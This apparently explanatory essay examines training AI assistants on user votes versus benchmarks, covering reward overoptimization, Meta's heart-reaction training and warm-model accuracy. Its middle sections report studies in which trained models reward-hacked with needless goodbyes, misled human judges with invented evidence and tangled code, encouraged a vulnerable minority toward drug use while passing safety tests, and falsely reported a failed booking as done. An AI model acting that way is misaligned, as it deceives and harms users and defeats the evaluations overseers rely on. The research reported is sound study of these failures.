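In the first stage, the DeepSeek-trained assistant came last. Its median answer was 61 tokens long, and many answers were too short to be useful. The agent then rewrote the assistant's system prompt and trained it on a mix of data in which the winning answers from its comparisons were repeated 60 times. The median answer grew to 508 tokens, and the gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35.

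Length and formatting seem to account for a good part of this gain. The gap shrank by 305 points without style control but by only 172 with it, and one agent in the experiment concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. But the assistant also improved on tests where style doesn't matter. Its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 14.9 to 26.9, and its harmful-compliance score on StrongREJECT fell from 12.2 to 1.2. Its WildBench score rose more than any other assistant's. The median over 12 benchmarks rose by only 4 points, so it barely reflected the change. Most likely, voters had noticed a real defect, though the extra training on other data may also have helped to fix it.

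GPT-6 Astra instead used its votes to review 170 comparisons and write 76 corrected answers, then briefly trained its assistant on those answers, with a penalty for drifting from the earlier version. The assistant's median answer length fell from 519 tokens to 305, and its benchmark progress rose from 76% to 87%. It stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct when style was controlled for, but its deficit without style control grew from 21 points to 93. In 65 direct battles, many of them with web search, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and the Astra-trained assistant won 18.

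A developer would probably have rejected the Astra-trained assistant based on raw votes, but would have released it based on benchmarks. The DeepSeek-trained assistant, whose benchmark progress was only about 45%, also beat it by 18 votes to 10. A margin that small could be luck, but the raw votes did not reflect the Astra-trained assistant's large lead in capability.

The MiniMax-trained assistant became less safe. Its StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5, while its gap to NVIDIA Instruct narrowed by 68 points. This doesn't show that training on approval caused the harm, because MiniMax was the agent that didn't train on the votes. It trained the assistant on its own answers to public prompts, and finally on mathematics problems with checkable solutions. The case shows that a model can become more popular and more dangerous at the same time, and that people comparing everyday answers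 may not notice the danger.

Among the nine assistants whose agents used the votes, no StrongREJECT score rose by more than half a point, and three fell by more than seven. Other safety results were less reassuring. The assistant trained by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro dropped from 84.7 to 56.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. The agent trained it on preferred answers but also used generated data and blended several versions of the model, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

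None of the 20 benchmarks is a dedicated test of sycophancy, so RSI Arena can't show whether the agents' use of votes made their assistants more willing to agree with a user's mistake.

### How far can a developer push a reward?

RSI Arena compares each assistant before and after one round of feedback. An older study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), examined what happens as a developer optimizes harder against a learned reward. Human votes at every step would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to supply the true score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score along the way.

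In the simplest version, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the same measure of distance that RLHF penalizes. The constant α describes how much true quality the reward model adds at first, and β how quickly its errors catch up. The curve rises until d = α/2β and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β × log d in place of β × d, which gives the same rise and fall over a longer distance.

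The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the real formula for how far best-of-n moves the model.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 60,000 answers is about as good as picking the best of four, even though the small reward model's own score rises with every row of the table. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

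If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, choosing answers with higher scores would raise the gold score less than expected, but never lower it. The fall therefore means something else is wrong with the highest-scoring answers. For example, the reward model may have learned that confident answers are usually good, and the search may find answers far more confident than any in the reward model's training data.

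Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. A larger language model didn't over-optimize noticeably more. The KL penalty worked much like stopping earlier and didn't raise the best gold score for a given distance from the initial model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Each agent in RSI Arena had around 250 comparisons. The agents could start from better models and public preference data, but one chose checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did.

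Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but found no explicit law for it.

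The gold score in this experiment is a prediction of what people prefer. The curve therefore shows where a reward model stops predicting those preferences accurately. It doesn't show where the preferences stop serving people's interests. A perfect reward model would prevent the decline, but the model trained on it would still learn any preference people have for the reply that confirms 20%.

### Training on hearts

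Meta tested training on approval with real users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction. They do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

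| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% sounds larger than it is. It amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers.

The goodbyes are a small, clear case of reward hacking. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The most heavily optimized model began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. But the goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% gain in hearts. If "bye" doubled the chance of a heart and appeared in another 2.1% of answers, the total would rise by about 2%.

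Most of the remaining gain seems to come from tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length changed by no more than 2%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where people may want a warmer tone. Much of the change in those conversations can fairly be called harmless restyling.

The helpfulness score complicates that description. It comes from a reward model trained on the choices of expert annotators, so the 16% drop means that users and expert annotators would disagree about which version is better. Neither the score nor the A/B test, which counted hearts, measures correctness. Han and colleagues also found that their model for predicting hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The warmer model might have received more hearts even if it had also made more mistakes.

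### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether changing a model's tone affects its accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the answers in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs. They did not use user approval as a training signal.

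The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models on all four sets of factual questions. The average increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.2 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions. The gap between the two groups widened to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

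Two well-known benchmarks showed almost none of this. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these scores would have concluded that the new tone had no drawbacks.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause the extra errors. When two of the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, also increased errors, but less consistently.

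Meta's experiment suggests that training on heart reactions makes a model warmer, and Ibrahim and colleagues show that making a model warmer can make it less accurate. Neither study tested both steps on the same model. The warm rewrites Ibrahim and colleagues used for training may also have taught models more than tone, such as to avoid contradicting the user. The size of the accuracy loss could be quite different for a model that learned warmth from heart reactions while also being rewarded for accuracy.

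### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to see. They used two tasks with known solutions so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, which people had three minutes to judge. In the other, it wrote a program, which computer-science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge.

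For the passages, the reward came from a model based on either Chatbot Arena votes or earlier human judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly improved. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

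| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The people hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. That model had become better at inventing convincing evidence and writing tangled programs that passed simple tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and people were misled far less often.

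Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and attribute a significant portion of the findings to major bugs. In the passage task, the training code cut passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The reward model wasn't given the passage. When the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, the model could earn a higher reward only by being more persuasive.

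When the critics supplied the full passages and switched to a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward and used no human evaluators. The original team defends the missing passage as a realistic way to simulate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but a narrower result is still useful. If the judge can't check an answer and the model can't easily find a better one, training on approval will improve the argument for the answer but not the answer itself. Many real votes meet the first condition, since a shop owner who doesn't redo the calculation is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage. The second condition matters just as much. If the model can easily work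 out the correct answer of 25%, training is less likely to teach it to defend 20%, unless the owner prefers to hear 20%.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Even if most users reward good answers, a small minority may teach a model something harmful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users because testing it on real users would have been unethical. A language model played users who asked for personal advice, talked about politics or wanted to book a trip, and who rated the answers they received thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those ratings.

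In one set of conversations, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice higher, but 2% rated encouragement higher. The model learned to identify the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged them, while continuing to advise everyone else properly.

An A/B test would make such a model look better. Suppose ordinary users approve of 70% of answers before and after training, while approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 30% to 90%. Overall approval then rises from 69.2% to 70.4%. These figures are invented, but overall approval would rise in any case like this, because the majority sees no change and the people at risk are more satisfied.

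Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior. Adding safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on these tests.

Filtering the training data with another language model helped more but had a side effect in the booking task. The simulated booking tool always failed, and users gave bad ratings when the model reported the failure. Without a filter, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. With a filter that removed such lies, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning the weather at their destination. The filtering model was much less likely to flag these responses.

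The simulation makes exploitation easier than it would be in practice. The users' descriptions often stated that they were gullible or independent, although the researchers report that the result didn't depend on that wording. The simulated users were also more predictable than people, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a model for encouraging them to harm themselves. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group from ratings alone, but it doesn't show how often commercial training produces this. The same kinds of harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to one small Llama model.

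Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because a general-purpose test may not include the kind of user the model has learned to treat differently. Usually only the developer has those conversations.

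## Whose judgement should count: what users choose, or what serves them?

In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, users who wanted encouragement to take drugs gave the model better ratings when it encouraged them. Calling that result a failure means judging the model by something other than user approval. Benchmarks don't settle whose judgement should count, because someone has to decide what they should test. The main views differ on whether to rely on users, better-informed judges, or written principles.

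### Choice, considered preference and welfare

"Preference" can mean what people pick or what they would pick on reflection. If the shop owner picks the reply that confirms 20%, that is a momentary choice. After redoing the sum, the owner would pick the reply that says 25%. This is a considered preference, the choice a person would make with the relevant facts and time to think. The owner's welfare is how well their life goes, which may depend on whether they can repay the loan. Even a considered preference can conflict with welfare, because an owner who understands the figures perfectly may still borrow too much.

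*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal through their behavior, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their well-being, and moral values. Gabriel makes three objections to revealed preferences. People sometimes want things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little.

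Using informed preferences avoids mistakes caused by missing facts, but a developer can't observe these preferences and has to estimate what a better-informed user would want. People with full information may also still want to harm themselves or others. Using well-being as the target deals better with self-harm, and Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on its core elements, such as health, education and relationships. But an action can serve someone's interests and still be wrong, as when theft benefits the thief, so Gabriel chooses values as the target, which raises the problem of whose values to use.

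What a vote measures also depends on the question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but some of them might think, all things considered, that the model shouldn't generate them. A developer who treated that yes as approval would misread the data.

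### How usage can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person with two conflicting sets of preferences. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

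In the model, a thoughtful self decides whether to open the app and gets all the benefit that counts. An impulsive self sometimes carries on regardless. The expected results of a visit are

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is the value of each item to the thoughtful self, and W is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, q is the chance that the thoughtful self still has something to gain, and p is the chance that the impulsive self wants one more. The first part of each formula covers the visit while it is still useful, and the second covers the time after that, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item.

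Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the items could also be a chatbot's messages. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.6 and q is 0.8. The user then gets five useful messages on average, and the benefit is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The third column below shows what happens if the developer only makes the chatbot harder to put down. In the last column, the same change also makes each message more enjoyable, so v rises by 0.8 × p.

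| Impulsive pull (p) | Session length | Benefit if only the pull changes | Benefit if messages also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 messages | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 messages | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 messages | 0 | 3 |

In the third column, usage rises as the benefit disappears. A stronger pull would make the expected benefit negative, and the user would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with a benefit of zero. Better content can produce the same usage figures. If the developer raised q to 0.875 and left p at zero, sessions would also last eight messages, but the benefit would be 4.8. The developer can't tell from session length alone whether the pull got stronger or the content got better.

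The last column matters for the argument about warm chatbots because it shows that a feature can be hard to resist, helpful to users in moderation, and harmful in excess.

The model applies better to usage data than to side-by-side votes, because voting is more deliberate than scrolling. It also gives some support to developers who care about return visits, since the thoughtful self returns only if it expects to gain something. That support is limited because the model assumes people can predict how a visit will go, and because an expected gain just above zero is enough to bring them back. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the thoughtful self's wishes are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks users should have the final say might not accept that.

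### The case for letting users decide

Huang and colleagues argue that since assistants are built to serve people, "the ultimate test is whether users prefer them." Arena's design follows the same idea, because visitors ask their own questions and nobody tells them what a good answer looks like.

Users also know things that outside graders don't. In Prolific's data, an answer that fit the user's situation one standard deviation better had 21% higher odds of winning when the models were otherwise equal. Most of that effect remained after Prolific accounted for how well the answer achieved the user's goal. A grader who has never seen a user's shop might not notice that a reply recommends a marketing plan the user can't afford.

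But an owner who votes for 20% without checking it isn't expressing a preference for wrong figures, and would probably be annoyed to learn that the vote had rewarded one. The vote also leaves out others with a stake, such as the bank, which would rely on the figure in the letter.

Huang and colleagues hold a weaker version of the view. They describe votes as partial measurements of what people value and want independent tests of capability and safety alongside them. This position is easier to defend, because being liked is only part of an assistant's job and doesn't show that it has done the rest.

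### The case for informed judges

Surge AI, a company that sells expert data to AI developers, argues that arena votes reward whatever looks better at a glance. It gives the example of a user who wanted to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this a thrilling challenge and gave a five-year plan with invented figures for real companies. The losing answer pointed out that this would take a ten-million-fold return, which was impossible.

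Surge AI's own leaderboard, Antidote, is meant to favor the answer a person would still be glad of a month later. Its graders are professionals who submit questions from their own past work and lives, often weeks old, so they may already know how things turned out. They run the code and check the citations. When a user asked how to repair dopamine receptors, graders opened the links in one impressive-looking answer and found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims.

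This method comes closer to a considered preference than an ordinary vote does, partly because the grader is the person who had the problem. But Surge AI profits if developers lose faith in public votes, and the examples it picked show that voters sometimes reward nonsense, not how often they do. "Two-second votes" is a slogan rather than a measurement. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed all their checks. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks, but these used an off-topic answer, which is much easier to spot than a false citation.

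Experts have authority over only some parts of an answer. A pharmacologist can judge better than most users whether a paper supports a claim. But Surge AI also relies on its graders' taste, and dismisses metaphor-heavy prose that "a high schooler might call great writing". Readers who enjoy that prose haven't made a mistake that an expert could correct. Credentials may also be the wrong qualification. In another of Surge AI's examples, the person who caught a model inventing restaurants near Latham, New York, lived in the area.

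Choosing the judges is a value judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that on questions of harm, developers might give more weight to the views of the people most likely to suffer it, since they often know more about its effects. A panel of highly qualified graders could easily leave those people out.

### The case for written principles

If neither voters nor experts are always right, a developer can write down what the model should do and use both groups' judgements as evidence of whether it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor this approach, proposing that a general-purpose assistant follow a standard of what makes a good assistant rather than its user's preferences. Such an assistant would admit when it doesn't know what the user wants, respect the user's values and avoid harming others. When a choice is hard, it would help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know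 the best option.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, even when they describe it as learning preferences. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than which answer they would most enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

OpenAI revised its written standard, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. The revised spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and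 is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

By that standard, the reply that confirms 20% fails even if the owner likes it. OpenAI has also addressed this kind of case more directly in its rules. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant was not supposed to say yes to everything, and it could push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On the day of the October revision, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users to make it less flattering.

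Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should avoid flattery and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so the test is their considered preference. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude needn't insist on teaching them.

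One problem with written principles is that a model may not follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between OpenAI's rules and its models' behavior, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) acknowledged that the company's production models didn't yet fully reflect it. OpenAI has since built tests to measure how well its models follow the Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The tests make the rules easier to enforce, but they have the same weakness as other alignment tests if developers train against them.

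Principles can also be too general to decide hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the spec solid but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Respect for a user's agency can conflict with care for the user, and a list of values doesn't show which matters more.

The most serious problem is who writes the principles. The October 2025 Model Spec named three aims, and one was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. That is a normal concern for a company, but it gives users reason to doubt that the rules were written only for their benefit. Gabriel responds to disagreement about values by looking for a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could all accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise want everyone affected to help negotiate them. A document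 that a company drafts and revises itself falls well short of that, even if it is public.

### The protest over GPT-4o

The three views lead to different judgements of what happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5. Complaints about the new model's colder tone led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to a Wall Street Journal account reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). In a Reddit discussion with Sam Altman, one user wrote that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion," and argued that OpenAI should take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o as a measure of success.

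Someone who thinks users should decide would take this protest as strong evidence. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months, could compare it with its replacement and gave their reasons in writing. Their judgement is much closer to a considered preference than a quick vote between two unnamed models is. Companionship can also be a real benefit, and someone who values it isn't necessarily confused about what they are talking to.

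But GPT-4o had helped to create the preference it was now satisfying. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, yet did far better than expected on Arena. People's attachment to a model trained to be liked is evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the attachment is good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point more generally: when people's preferences have adapted to something that may be addictive, even their informed preferences may not be a safe guide.

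There was also evidence of harm. The Journal reported lawsuits from the families of users who had died by suicide or become delusional, and a support group that had collected 250 cases, most involving ChatGPT. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such problems. Because both groups selected themselves, these cases don't show that the typical protester was worse off, nor does the protest show that the typical user was better off.

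The evidence best fits a mixture of benefit and manipulation, as in the last column of the earlier table, but it can't show how much there was of each. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning willing users to GPT-4o or GPT-5 and comparing their sleep, friendships and mood after several months. They could also ask attached users for their opinion again after a few weeks without the model, and after explaining how OpenAI had trained it. If users still preferred the model after both, their preference would deserve much more weight.

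Losing the model overnight could hurt users even if their attachment to it was unhealthy. So bringing it back for a time was defensible, even if strong bonds aren't a measure of success. Limiting it to subscribers is harder to justify on principle. If it came back out of respect for users' choices, free users had the same claim to it, and a subscription wouldn't have made an unsafe model any safer. The reason may simply have been the cost of running a second model.

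### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

A developer that trains a model to disagree with people who would rather hear agreement can be accused of paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. The developer knows little about the lives of hundreds of millions of users and may be wrong about what helps them. It may also claim to be protecting users when its real motive is to avoid lawsuits. Gabriel warns that building powerful technology around one moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on people who reasonably reject it. A lonely person who enjoys a warm chatbot could fairly ask why a company or a panel of experts should take it away.

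The charge is much weaker against a correction. An owner who is told that growth was 25% can still write 20% in the letter, and is in a better position to decide. Flattery leaves them to decide on a false basis they never agreed to. Developers also have no neutral option, because every model has some default way of responding, and setting it by majority vote imposes the majority's taste on everyone else.

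#### Let users set the style

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", in which people can adjust a model as long as it stays within certain shared values or rules. ChatGPT's "candid" and "friendly" settings are a simple version of this. They let a lonely user keep a warm chatbot without making everyone else use one.

A style setting can also protect a considered preference from a momentary one. Someone who chooses "candid" while calm may want praise after a bad day. If the model stays candid, it is following the user's earlier decision. The user should still be able to change the setting, since considered preferences can change too.

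Ibrahim and colleagues found that making a model warmer can also make it less accurate, which is a weakness of this solution. Offering a friendly mode respects the user's choice only if that mode also gives the right percentage, and the developer has to test that.

#### Tell users what the model is doing

Disclosure lets people decide whether to accept a model's influence. A developer could publish its rules, explain that it trains on ratings and warn users that a particular mode is unusually supportive. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for a public Spec, that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

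But disclosure alone may not protect people much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery still swayed the participants who knew an AI had written it. A more specific warning might work better. Still, a company shouldn't treat a notice that users have read as permission to mislead them.

#### Limit choice only for truth or safety

A developer could set firm limits only where truth or safety is at stake and leave everything else to the user. Requiring truthfulness needn't rule out fiction. A user who asks the model to play an adoring fan knows the praise is pretend, but someone who asks whether their business plan is sound is relying on the answer.

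It is harder to decide whose judgement should count when safety is at stake. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. That supports refusing to help the owner deliberately deceive the bank, but not overruling someone who risks only their own health. A developer who overrules that person is being paternalistic and needs a further justification. The case for doing so is strongest when the harm would be severe or permanent and the person is unlikely to be making a considered choice, for example during a manic episode. It is weak when an adult simply wants more encouragement than an expert thinks is healthy.

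The model can also match its response to the risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm out of anger, and refuse if asked to harm others directly. In most conversations, an honest opinion is enough.

### Taste, fact and what lies between

Many disagreements about answers are matters of taste. In Prolific's study, participants praised some models for being thorough and complained about the same models' "walls of text". Models with a strong style ranked three to four places higher in the UK than in the US, and some models that focused on substance showed the opposite pattern. Readers are right by definition about whether a reply is too long or too cheerful for them.

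A useful test is whether new information would change the vote. The shop owner would probably switch replies on learning that the growth was 25%, so that disagreement is about a fact, and the answer key should settle it. A factual correction wouldn't change a reader's dislike of bullet points. A single vote often reflects both factual beliefs and taste. The owner may like the tone of the agreeable reply and also wrongly believe its arithmetic, in which case the vote is good evidence about tone but no evidence about the percentage.

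Whether a shop owner should take out a loan to expand depends partly on facts an expert can estimate, such as the interest and the likely sales. How much risk is worth taking for a bigger shop depends on what the owner cares about. An assistant should correct the owner's mistakes about the facts but let the owner decide how much risk to take.

Quarrels are different again because they involve another person. If a user asks whether they treated a friend badly, more facts may not settle the question, since reasonable people may judge the same behavior differently. The user's satisfaction with the answer doesn't settle it either, and the friend has a legitimate interest in the answer but doesn't get to vote on it. The user's vote can show whether the reply was kind and clear, but neither that vote nor an answer key can establish who should apologize.

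## How can developers combine the signals?

Votes and answer keys are good evidence about different things, so developers can try to use each signal for what it measures well. Before they change the training, though, they need to know why the signals disagree, because some disagreements are only noise and some come from a faulty test.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

Suppose a company has two versions of its assistant, A and B. Users prefer B in 54% of 4,000 side-by-side votes, but A answers 82% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, compared with 79% for B. The company can investigate in four steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

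The company should first check the margins of error. For the votes, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 4,000), or about ±1.5 points, so B's lead is real. For the benchmark, the company should compare the versions question by question. If only A is right on 70 questions and only B on 40, A leads by 3 points, with a margin of about 1.96 × √110 / 1,000, or ±2.1 points, so its lead is probably real too. Treating the scores as results from two separate tests would give a margin of ±3.5 points, and the 3-point gap would fall within it. If either lead had been within its margin, the conflict would not be established. Prolific groups the models on its leaderboard into statistical tiers for this reason.

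The next step is to control for style. B writes longer answers with more bold text, and adjusting for this reduces its share of the votes to about 52.5%, still ahead by more than the margin of error. Style therefore explains part of B's lead, though it may also make B's answers better.

The company then splits the votes by the kind of request.

| Kind of request | Votes | B's share | B's share with style control |
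|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and conversation | 1,600 | 55% | 52% |
| Questions with a checkable answer | 1,400 | 50% | 49% |
| Advice about the user's own plans | 1,000 | 58% | 58% |

Style accounts for most of B's lead in writing but none of its lead in advice. Splitting the advice votes by age or country shows little, but B won 64% of 500 votes when users had already stated their own view and 52% of 500 when they hadn't. Every extra split makes a chance finding more likely, so the company should confirm this difference on new votes.

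Finally, experts who didn't know which answer had won read the conversations in which users had stated a view. In 40% of B's 320 wins, B had endorsed a mistake that A corrected. In 10% of A's 180 wins, A had endorsed a mistake that B corrected. Giving those votes to the more accurate answer moves 128 votes to A and 18 to B, which leaves B with about 51% of all votes, or about 50% with style control.

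The benchmark needs the same scrutiny. Of the 70 questions that only A passed, the experts find 8 where the answer key rejected a correct answer from B. Of the 40 that only B passed, they find 3 where it rejected a correct answer from A. After these corrections, A still leads by 2.5 points, which is more than the margin of error of ±1.9.

In this case, the company should keep A and try to teach it B's formatting. It shouldn't copy B's advice, because much of that advice's appeal comes from flattery. If the experts had instead found B's advice equally accurate and more practical, the votes would have reflected a strength the benchmark didn't measure, as user ratings of GPT-5's coding may have done.

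### Using different signals for different tasks

The simplest way to combine the signals is to score tasks with checkable answers by correctness and the rest by preference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained this way. In its last round of reinforcement learning, rules scored the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, while reward models for helpfulness and safety scored answers to general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, which limited its influence on the reasoning that led to the answer.

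During the last round, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests that use a language model to estimate preference. Its reasoning scores also rose slightly, from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME and from 64.6 to 65.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. These results show that preference training need not lower task performance, but none of these benchmarks tests whether the model became more sycophantic.

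DeepSeek's model sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for staying in one language. Performance fell slightly, but they kept the reward because people found the reasoning easier to read. Developers can reasonably favor user preference over benchmark performance when the performance loss is small and known and readers are the best judges of the benefit.

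*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates the rewards further. The developers train specialist models for different domains, each with its own prompts and reward signals. They then use on-policy distillation in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for earlier DeepSeek models. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists, acting as teachers, assign to each next word. The developers therefore no longer have to add up rewards from different domains in a final stage. But distillation copies a teacher's faults as well as its skills, so a specialist that flatters users could pass the habit on.

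The main weakness of splitting by task is that many requests belong to more than one category. The shop owner's letter to the bank is a writing task, but it contains a checkable growth figure. If the developer scores the whole letter by preference, the wrong percentage goes unchecked. The developer has to check the figure, score the prose by preference, and decide how to combine the two results into a single reward.

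### Gates instead of weighted sums

Developers often add the rewards up. *DeepSeek-R1* does this, and so does *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents on a reward made up of 50% content, 20% format, 20% citation quality and 10% use of search. For correctness, C, and user approval, P, a weighted sum is

reward = w × C + (1 − w) × P

A gate pays for approval only if the answer is correct:

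reward = C × (1 + λP) / (1 + λ)

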